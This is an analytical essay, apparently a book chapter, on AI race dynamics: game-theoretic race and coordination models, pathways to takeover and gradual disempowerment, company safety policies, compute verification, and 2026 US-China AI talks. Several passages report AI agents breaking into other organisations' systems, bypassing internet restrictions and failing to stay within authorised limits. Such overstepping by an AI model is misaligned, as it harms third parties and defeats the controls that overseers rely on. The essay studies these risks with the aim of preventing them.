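Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's precautions affect the outcome, as they would if both states tested dangerous systems along the way. This race is riskier because each state bears some danger that it cannot reduce by its own efforts, and gains less from being careful. AI companies are in this position, since several of them run powerful systems at the same time.

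Historical examples from Emery-Xu and colleagues show how much a state's beliefs about its rival matter. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds by 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The researchers chose this case to illustrate their model, so it doesn't test the model, but it does show that a state can race hard even when it is already ahead.

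A bigger lead may not always be safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe another model, by Stafford and co-authors, in which a larger gap between rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up. A bitter enemy may prefer to gamble, which would explain the higher risk when enmity is high.

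All of these models assume that a developer can make disaster less likely by being careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead assumes that a catastrophe would harm every player equally, and that this harm counts the same whether a player waits or deploys. The harm therefore cancels out when a player compares the two options, so even an enormous catastrophe gives nobody a reason to wait.

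In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the size of the danger does matter. Two firms choose from moment to moment how fast to advance, while safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. When the leading system is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's.

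Suppose *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, and the danger is the same however far ahead of safety the firms are. Profits grow at a rate of 1 if both firms race and 0.5 if both keep pace with safety research. Racing therefore adds 0.5 to the growth rate, and when the rate of disaster is below 0.5, lasting restraint is impossible because either firm gains by breaking away. A firm whose rival will never slow down would lower its own growth rate by (1 − *g*)*α*, or 1, if it dropped to the safe speed, so it keeps racing unless the rate of disaster is above 1. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and restraint are both stable. Both firms prefer restraint, but each will race if it expects the other to.

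The two models differ on whether one actor's restraint reduces the danger it faces. The cancellation argument is close to right if a rival will build the same system a month later whatever anyone does, but Fudenberg and Koh's model fits better if the rival is also afraid and will slow down in response. Even that model gives reason to worry, because its firms care only about their own profits, and a danger that fell entirely on other people would not restrain them.

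Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems for a time, because a firm that abandons restraint builds a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that knowledge of a rival's capability is usually harmful, because teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot adjust it in response to what they learn later. Firms that keep watching each other can hold back when they see their rivals doing the same.

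### How much risk would rational rivals accept?

Dafoe analyzes the question as a *war of attrition*, a game in which two sides keep raising the risk until one gives up. This is equivalent to an auction in which everyone, including the loser, pays what they bid. A standard result is that each side's average bid is a third of the prize's average value to that side.

The figure of one third comes from a simple case. Suppose the prize is worth some amount between 0 and 1 to each side, every amount is equally likely, and each side knows only its own value. The best bid for a side that values the prize at *v* is *v*²/2. The average bid is 1/6 and the average value is 1/2, so the average bid is one third of the average value.

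Dafoe applies this to a leader who believes that winning the AI race would improve on the present by as much as nuclear war would worsen it. On this model, the leader should be willing to keep racing until the chance of nuclear war reaches 33%. He also cites research on contests in which two rivals use up half the value of a prize competing for it. Dafoe considers it good news that rational actors don't race all the way to the bottom, but a one-in-three chance of nuclear war is still a very large risk.

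He expects a real race to be worse, partly because the leaders would be in one for the first time. In an all-pay auction, where losing bidders also pay, a $10 prize can raise $100 because some bidders don't realise until too late that all but one of them should have stayed out. The dangers of advanced AI are also unfamiliar and hard to forecast. Leaders may be overconfident or want to win for its own sake, and they have more to lose by backing down once national honour or the survival of their regime seems to be at stake.

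Dafoe's last reasons are that rivals may misjudge each other's risk-taking and disagree about what is risky, which the simple models assume does not happen. Nobody can easily inspect how carefully another country's engineers have tested a system, and experts disagree about which tests matter. Each side may believe that it is the careful one and take more risks to keep up with a rival it considers reckless.

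The one-third figure shows that a leader can accept a very large risk without being foolish or badly informed. It is not a forecast, because it depends on how the value of the prize varies and on how highly leaders rate it, which nobody has measured.

### How one race leads to three catastrophes

The models above have a single undifferentiated disaster. Two papers by overlapping groups of philosophers and political scientists describe the separate dangers of a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of intellectual work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do something comparably bad:

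- Misaligned AGI takes power from people.
- A person or group uses aligned AGI to dominate the world.
- A state attacks to stop a rival from getting AGI first.
- Rapid advances disrupt one part of society after another until the damage becomes irreversible.
- People hand over power to AI systems bit by bit, because anyone who refuses falls behind, even though each system does what its user intends.

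They argue that racing makes all five dangers more likely because it puts speed before caution and leaves society less time to adapt. They also point out that a technical solution to alignment would by itself deal with only the first danger, because the other four can happen with AI systems that do what they are told.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) identify three dangers of an AI race. A country that races may lose and be at the winner's mercy, it may start a war, or everyone may lose control of AI that is far more intelligent than people. Earlier arms races also carried the first two risks. The three dangers closely match the catastrophes of totalitarian rule, war and loss of control, except that losing to a rival leads to lasting totalitarian rule only if the rival is or becomes a totalitarian state that can keep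 its power. Rendall and colleagues add that winning could also lead to totalitarian rule, because an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in the United States.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, like others, have worked out the pathway to loss of control in the most detail. They use a simple picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as its capabilities stay within the range that developers know how to handle. Tests can show that a developer is about to leave that range, but this helps only if the developer can stop, and a race makes stopping harder. Much safety research consists of such tests, so racing makes existing research less useful.

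Racing also leaves less time for new safety research. If development goes twice as fast, each generation of AI is the most advanced for half as long, so researchers have half as long to study it, or to use it as an assistant, before a more dangerous one replaces it. People who favour racing reply that slowing AI down would also slow alignment research, because researchers need advanced systems to study. That is a good reason to build the next system eventually, but not a reason to shorten the time between systems.

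A better argument for racing comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that the United States should get well ahead of China so that it could use part of its lead to work on safety. The race model partly supports him, since the leader's safety is *D*/*e* and therefore rises with *D*. However, the effort to increase *D* may also increase *e*, and if both double, safety doesn't change. Rendall and colleagues also object that China might attack before the United States reached superintelligence. They add that an American government that had won the race might not care to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would.

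### Are the dangers really independent?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call their five risks independent and argue that having several raises the chance that at least one occurs. They say the risks rest on substantially different assumptions, so someone who rejects one risk has little reason to reject the others. They acknowledge that all five assume large advances in AI, but anyone who wants to race for AGI must assume this too.

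The second risk, world domination by whoever controls AGI, is possible only if AGI gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage. The third, an attack on the leader, requires a government to believe that it does. In the same paper, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such an advantage is less likely than supporters of racing think, because rivals could steal the leading system or sabotage it. If they are right, winning the race is worth less, but the second risk is also smaller, and the third will shrink once governments agree with them. The fourth and fifth risks don't require a decisive advantage, and both grow when society has little time to adapt and competitors cannot agree to slow down.

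Some of the risks may also exclude each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say in a footnote that evidence against a takeover by misaligned AI could raise the probability of catastrophic misuse, presumably because AI that obeys its owner is more useful to a tyrant.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a shared cause can matter. If each of the five risks has a probability of 5% and they are statistically independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 22.6%. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance of a race, that each risk is 9% with a race and 1% without, and that the risks are otherwise independent. Each still has an overall probability of 5%, but the chance of at least one disaster falls slightly, to 21.2%, because the disasters are more likely to occur together. Preventing the race would cut that chance to 4.9%.

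The claim that the risks are independent is therefore too strong, but the argument against racing doesn't depend on it. Because the risks share a cause, restraint in AI development can reduce them all at once. The argument does require evidence that racing substantially raises each risk, and for that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely mainly on reasoning and on models like the ones above.

### What AI companies have done

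The behaviour of AI companies provides some direct evidence. Several safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, saying the company was putting commercial deadlines ahead of safety. OpenAI closed its team for aligning superintelligent AI the same year, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reports that the company never gave the team the promised fifth of its computing power. Other explanations are possible, such as a disagreement about which research was worth doing.

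Changes to written policies are easier to interpret, because some of them mention rivals. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its Claude models need, used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*) and Transformer (*The end of voluntary pauses*) reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in the race model follows almost the same rule, taking precautions in proportion to its lead.

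OpenAI already had a clause of this kind in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to announce it.

When clauses like these make each company's standards depend on its rivals' standards, one company's lapse permits the others to follow. The gradual slide towards lower safety described by the race model then becomes possible even if every company keeps its word. The clauses still have a reasonable defence, because a careful company that stops alone may leave the frontier to a careless one. The new Anthropic policy also introduced regular risk reports, which give outsiders something to check, and a weaker promise doesn't prove that any model is less safe.

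Events later in 2026 suggest that AI companies can pause risky work despite competition. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

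In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in the training, testing and tool use of its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). Days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

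OpenAI shelved a flagship product although no law required it to. A company that competition had left with no choice would have released it. This is the strongest counter-evidence, because a test result prompted the decision before the model could harm the public. The summer pauses are weaker evidence, because they followed an actual break-in, lasted weeks, and did not stop OpenAI from beginning to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the incidents may have persuaded the companies that the danger to their own business was high enough to justify restraint. It is unknown whether they would show the same restraint about a danger that no test had yet revealed, with a rival a few weeks behind.

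The companies don't seem to think voluntary restraint is enough. As Fudenberg and Koh recount, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort. Critics suspected the companies of wanting rules that would protect them from new competitors.

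### Is there a race at all?

Some researchers think talk of an AI arms race is mostly wrong. Dafoe wrote in his handbook chapter that most geopolitical activity in AI concerned supply chains, infrastructure, scientific capability and prestige, not weapons. He preferred the terms "strategic technology competition" and "AI race". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum went further in 2025 and denied that there was a race to AGI. They argued that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved freely between companies and countries, and many developers published their models for anyone to download. States in a real race would have kept this work secret, as they did with nuclear weapons.

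The sceptics' main example is China. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance comes almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in avoiding regulation. American policy has not been consistent with a race either, since the US government has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

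This evidence is limited because a secret programme would not show up in public statements. Rendall and colleagues themselves also cite an October 2025 news report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Their argument is about governments, but companies can race even if their governments do not, and the clauses in the companies' safety policies suggest that they watch each other closely.

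If the sceptics are right that China isn't yet racing to build advanced AI, American policy matters more, because a race is easier to prevent before it starts. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe, even wrongly, that the United States is racing, just as the United States built missiles in the 1950s to catch up with a Soviet arsenal that hardly existed.

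Another objection is that competition can reward safety. Some precautions improve a product, whereas in the race model every precaution slows a team down. A model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell, and a company whose AI deletes customers' files will lose customers to a competitor. Dafoe cites Boeing as a firm that took excessive risks under commercial pressure, but the two crashes of its 737 MAX also cost it a great deal of money.

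Customers can reward only the safety they can see, though. A business that tries an AI system for a month will learn whether the system makes mistakes in the accounts, but not whether the system would behave differently if it had the chance to escape human control. The business also has little reason to pay more for a system that makes a distant war or dictatorship less likely. Competition can push developers towards safety when buyers notice a failure quickly and are harmed by it themselves, but the three catastrophes would mostly harm people who had not bought the systems.

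## Why parties who want restraint fail to agree on it

Customers will not pay for safety they cannot see, but rival developers or governments could agree to slow down together. Such agreements can fail because a party gains by breaking them even when everyone else keeps them. They can also fail when every party would comply if it trusted the others to do the same. The parties may also have no way to check on one another or punish cheating. The remedy depends on the problem, since talks that build trust can remove doubt but will not stop a party that always meant to cheat.

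### From the prisoner's dilemma to the stag hunt

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model a game in which two states each choose whether to race to build AGI or hold back. They start with payoffs based on the case for racing, then revise them three times. The table shows one state's payoffs in each version.

| Outcome | Case for racing | Racing causes catastrophes | Winning may not bring dominance | Cooperation has its own benefits |
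|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| This state races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original payoffs form a *prisoner's dilemma*. If the rival holds back, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because a state that believes its rival's promise still gains by breaking its own.

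Lowering the value of a two-sided race from 2 to 1 makes the result worse but doesn't change either side's choice. The next revision lowers the value of racing alone to 3, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance. Holding back now does as well as racing if the rival is certain to hold back, but a government that saw any chance of its rival racing would still do better to race.

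The last revision raises the value of joint restraint to 5, because states that work together could share safety research, agree on standards and become less likely to fight. This produces an *assurance game*, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. It is often called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint has an expected value of 5*p* and racing has an expected value of 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one third.

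Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the numbers is meaningful, so the one-third threshold is just an illustration. Supporters of racing would dispute that order. Someone who thinks a world led by their own country is far better than any shared arrangement will value winning the race alone above joint restraint, which puts them back in the prisoner's dilemma.

Doubt also grows with the number of parties. Suppose a government is 80% sure that each of five rivals will hold back, and a single racer is enough to spoil the agreement. If the rivals decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is slightly less than 33%, just below the threshold.

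### When shared danger makes restraint stable

The revised table raises the value of cooperation but doesn't show how large a shared danger has to be to make restraint worthwhile. To find out, we can add to the original payoffs a catastrophe that would lower each state's payoff by 20 units, whoever caused it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if one state races and 15% if both do. Racing alone is then worth 4 − 2 = 2, racing together 2 − 3 = −1, and being left behind 0 − 2 = −2, while joint restraint is still worth 3. This is a stag hunt, in which a state should hold back if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will too.

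Let *a* be the expected loss that one racing state causes and *b* the further loss that a second one adds. In the example, *a* is 2 and *b* is 1. With the original payoffs:

> joint restraint is stable when *a* > 1
>
> holding back is best even against a rival who races when *b* > 2

If the rival's system would be enough to cause the catastrophe by itself, *b* is small and stopping alone achieves almost nothing, however large the danger is.

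The two governments may also disagree about the danger. Suppose the second one puts the chances of catastrophe at 2% and 3%. Racing alone is then worth 3.6 to it, more than the 3 it would get from joint restraint, and it also prefers to race if its rival races. The first government, knowing this, would get −1 from racing and −2 from restraint, so it races as well. Reassurance about intentions would not help here, because the two governments need evidence about the danger that both trust.

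Rivals who meet repeatedly have another reason to hold back, since a cheat can expect retaliation. In the original prisoner's dilemma, suppose each state holds back until it catches the other racing, and then races forever. A cheat gains one unit per period until its rival notices, and loses one unit per period afterwards. If the rival notices after one period, cheating leaves a state no better off if it values each period at least half as much as the one before. If the rival takes four periods to notice, that minimum rises to 84%.

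In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that AI development fails the conditions for this kind of cooperation: the players must be patient, the game must have no final round, and everyone must be able to see what the others do. Later game theory has relaxed the requirement of perfect observation, but a decisive strategic advantage would create a final round, because the losers could no longer retaliate. Dasdan also claims that AI is harder to coordinate on than nuclear weapons were. His evidence includes the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. That is weak evidence about peacetime, because countries already at war had little restraint left to lose. His diagnosis also assumes that racing is best whatever the other side does, which is the point in dispute.

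### Inspection and its dangers

Verification lets a state see whether its rival is complying, and enforcement penalizes cheating. In a stag hunt, verification may be enough, because a state that can see its rival holding back wants to do the same. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a state gains one extra unit by racing while its rival holds back. To deter this, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed one unit. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty must be more than 2 units, and if they catch a tenth, more than 10.

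The penalty also has to come before the violator becomes too strong to punish. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that enforcement would have to be very strong and perhaps respond even to small violations. They find few concrete proposals beyond severe economic sanctions.

Inspection can also make a state less secure. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that rivals seldom agree to arm less, even though they could save a great deal of money, mainly because of a trade-off between transparency and security. An agreement has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to show that the state is complying, but not so much that its rival learns how to defeat it. If no form of inspection meets both conditions, the two sides can't reach an agreement even if both want one.

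After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had to admit inspectors looking for banned weapons. What the inspectors learned about Iraqi bases and security forces could also help the United States bomb them, so the regime had a reason to obstruct inspections whether or not it had banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off between verification and security in great-power competition between the world wars and in the Cold War. They calculate that these three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Later in the Cold War, satellites eased the problem for some weapons by making it possible to count missile silos without revealing how to destroy the missiles inside.

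The trade-off looks severe for AI. An inspector who checks what a data centre is computing may also learn how the model works, where its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) are stored and how to sabotage the building. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where a company at level 5 can keep out the best-equipped states. A company that can barely protect its models today has good reason to fear that inspections would make theft and sabotage easier.

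### The plan to control the atom

In 1946, an American committee that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed a way to stop a nuclear arms race before it began. The committee concluded that inspection alone could not work, because a country could use the same plants for peaceful purposes and for bombs. It therefore proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Any country that built such a plant would then be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to guess what the plant was for.

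Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Either order required one side to trust the other. Under the Soviet proposal, the Americans would have had to disarm before they could inspect the Soviet Union. Under the American plan, the Soviets would have had to admit foreign inspectors while only the Americans had the bomb. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

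Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021) find in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that the support may be tenuous or cynical. Some American officials backed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy because they expected the Soviets to refuse it and take the blame. Secrecy also did harm, since few of those debating the bomb knew the basic facts about it.

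It is hard to tell which cause of the failure was decisive. Better inspection would have changed nothing if Stalin was determined to have a bomb whatever the Americans did, but a different order of steps might have helped if he mainly feared an American attack. The precedent shows that governments can seriously consider giving up control of a new weapon, though none did so in this case.

### Why AI is harder to monitor than nuclear material

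A nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which are scarce, heavy and radioactive. Inspectors can weigh these materials, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file that fits on a few disks. Anyone who steals it has a complete copy, and the owner still has the original.

The chips used to train a dangerous model can also run a bank's customer service, so owning them doesn't prove that someone is training such a model. Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs. If the computing power required for a given capability halved every year, a limit on computing power would have to shrink to 1/32 of its original size within five years to give the same protection.

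Chips are still the easiest part of AI to monitor. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a frontier developer needs very many of them, housed in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. Most proposals for verifying an agreement therefore focus on computing power.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes one such system. Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep a log of the whole training run. Inspectors would later take a sample of chips, compare their fingerprints with the log and repeat parts of the calculation to check that the log was genuine. If 1 in 100 of a country's chips had taken part in a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The fingerprints wouldn't reveal the model, but repeating the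 calculation would require equipment that both sides trusted not to leak it.

The sample is useful only if it covers every chip, so Shavit's scheme also requires someone to track chips from the factory onwards. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) describes less intrusive methods, such as satellite images, energy-use records and whistleblower reports, which could help to find undeclared data centres but cannot show what a data centre is computing.

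American export controls show how hard chips are to track, even for the country whose companies design most of them. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that in November 2026 the US government was investigating possible smuggling of AI chips. It also restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips in other countries, which lets them use chips without importing them. An international agreement would have the advantage that both governments had promised to help, but it would face the same methods of evasion.

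Verification may work best for a limited period. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that developers will eventually be able to train advanced systems without large data centres, by using better algorithms and spreading chips over many places. Until then, frontier development may still need clusters that are fairly easy to detect. Limits on computing power could delay development by some years, but could not sustain a permanent ban.

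### How failed agreements lead to each catastrophe

Coordination failure leads more directly to loss of control than to war or totalitarian rule. Even if safety tests alarm several developers at once, the tests protect no one if each developer keeps going because it expects the others to.

The lack of an agreed way to explain accidents may add as much to the risk of war as the lack of limits on weapons, because an honest denial of an attack would sound the same as a false one. OpenAI admitted in 2026 that its AI agents had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks what would happen if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He says it is unclear how either government could assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately.

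Opponents of a dictatorship also face a stag hunt. Many people would join a march of a hundred thousand but not one of fifty, because the police can easily arrest fifty people. In Leipzig in October 1989, the Monday demonstrations grew from about 70,000 people to more than 100,000 in a week, partly because each march showed onlookers how many others agreed with them. A regime that reads every message and identifies every face can stop people from showing each other that they agree, even if most of them want the regime gone.

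### Handing over decisions because rivals do

Coordination failure can also lead to loss of control without a race to one powerful system or a sudden disaster. Paul Christiano described a slow version in *What failure looks like* (2019). In it, AI systems become very good at achieving measurable goals, such as raising reported profits or reducing recorded crime, and less good at achieving the goals those figures stand for. Organisations that use the systems do better than those that don't. Over time, society comes to run on decisions that nobody fully understands, and people lose the ability to change direction.

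Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) emphasizes competition more. In one of his stories, companies automate their management one after another because automated companies are faster and cheaper. These companies trade mostly with each other, grow very quickly, and eventually use up resources that people need to live. Replacing one company's AI with a better-behaved system wouldn't help, because a less scrupulous competitor would take over its business.

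*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and co-authors, 2025) extends the argument to the state and culture. It claims that institutions have served ordinary people partly out of need. Companies needed workers and customers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator had to keep enough people willing to work and fight. As AI takes over these roles, institutions can neglect people with fewer consequences. The changes may also reinforce each other. A government that raises most of its taxes from automated companies has a reason to favour them, and the companies can then spend money to influence what voters read and believe.

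Christiano objects to Critch's scenario. He argues that if AI systems do what their owners want, the owners can ask them where events are heading and get expert help in negotiating a way out, so the scenario also requires some misalignment. The objection is strong if parties fail to agree because of doubt or ignorance, since good advisers could help them find and verify an agreement. It is weaker if each company gains by defecting whatever the others do, because a loyal adviser would then recommend defection.

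Another objection is that people can keep power without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, but they vote, own property and have considerable political influence. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and many oil-rich governments without them have ignored their citizens. This suggests that whether people keep power depends on the institutions in place when AI takes over the work.

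A small group of owners or officials might also keep command of the AI systems while most people lost control, which would be closer to oligarchy or dictatorship than to loss of control by humanity as a whole. Kulveit and co-authors expect the owners to face pressure to delegate to AI as well, because those who insist on making their own decisions will lose to those who delegate. That depends on how much human oversight slows a company down and how much it helps. If a human manager slows a company by 1% but prevents expensive mistakes, competition will favour keeping the manager.

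The evidence for the slow route is mostly reasoning about incentives, but people in the industry take the possibility seriously. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that society should not accept a "handover" to AI, and that researchers would have to depart from the "default path" to avoid one.

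### The attempts of 2026

Events in autumn 2026 tested whether people who say they want restraint can agree on it. Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. Neither company made a similar promise to slow down. A company in a stag hunt would behave this way, taking the easier step alone and the harder one only with others, but so would a company that wanted credit for caution and had no intention of slowing down.

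Competition law also gives companies reason to be wary of agreeing to restrict their output. The computer scientists' open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appealed instead to the US government, which could bind all American developers at once.

The government chose a voluntary accord, which Donald Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor could reduce companies' doubts about one another, but the accord has no legal force, and none of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI.

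Trump has also ruled out stronger international rules. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reports. But Mint cites a Fox News report from the same week in which Trump said both he and Xi Jinping wanted regulations, so his position isn't entirely clear. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for AI always to remain under human control, but it reports no offer to slow down.

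The balance between the United States and China helps explain why they fail to agree on restraint. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A freeze would preserve the American lead, so China has a reason to refuse one, and the United States has little reason to offer one if it expects its lead to grow.

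Washington has also tried to slow China down. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a policy of racing as one that prioritizes avoiding limits on one's own development and slowing one's competitors. American policy that month was closer to this definition than to their 2025 claim that no race was under way.

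### The incident channel and the dialogue

The two governments did agree on narrower steps. Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent led a first dialogue on AI in September 2026. At a summit in Washington that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

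The channel could ease fears that an accident is an attack, but only if both sides know what to report. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then need technical staff and a common threshold for reporting to each other. An AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in the other country would probably trigger a report. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

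A Chinese commentary, Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, says China and the United States need to agree on what counts as a major risk, how quickly to report an incident, what information to share and what to do about a government that fails to report. The last point is the hardest, because a government that hides an incident may never be found out.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised greater cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The date of the officials' dialogue is less certain. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November, while on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned for that month. Neither article reports an outcome.

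The most concrete product of the talks was a spoken understanding about war. Bessent said on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes this. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Xi had made a narrower agreement with Joe Biden in November 2024 that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

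TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the new pledge. Verification would be very difficult, since a foreign observer can see a missile launch but not whether an officer thought about it first. The pledge might survive anyway, because most commanders have their own reasons not to want a machine to start a war, but those reasons weaken if the other side's machines are faster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to decide and act more quickly than its adversaries. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make.

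## How shifting power and faster decisions make war more likely

War kills people and destroys property that the two sides could have shared, so two governments that understood this should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why even careful leaders might fight instead. He set aside leaders who are irrational and those who start wars because soldiers and citizens suffer the harm instead of them. His answers show several ways AI could make war more likely.

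### Why rational states fight

Suppose two states dispute a territory, each has a 50% chance of winning a war over it, and fighting would inflict losses on each side worth a tenth of the territory, whoever wins. War is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 of the territory to each state, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 40%. Even if one state has an 80% chance of winning, both prefer peace as long as the stronger state gets between 70% and 90%.

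States can fail to reach these settlements because of *private information*. Each government knows things about its own forces and determination that its rival doesn't. If both states believe they have a 70% chance of winning, each insists on at least 60% of the territory, and no split can satisfy them. They can't resolve the disagreement just by telling each other what they know, because each has a reason to exaggerate and because a government that explains how it would win may ruin its plan.

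A *commitment problem* arises when both sides know of a deal they prefer to war, but one will later have a reason to break it and no authority can enforce the deal.

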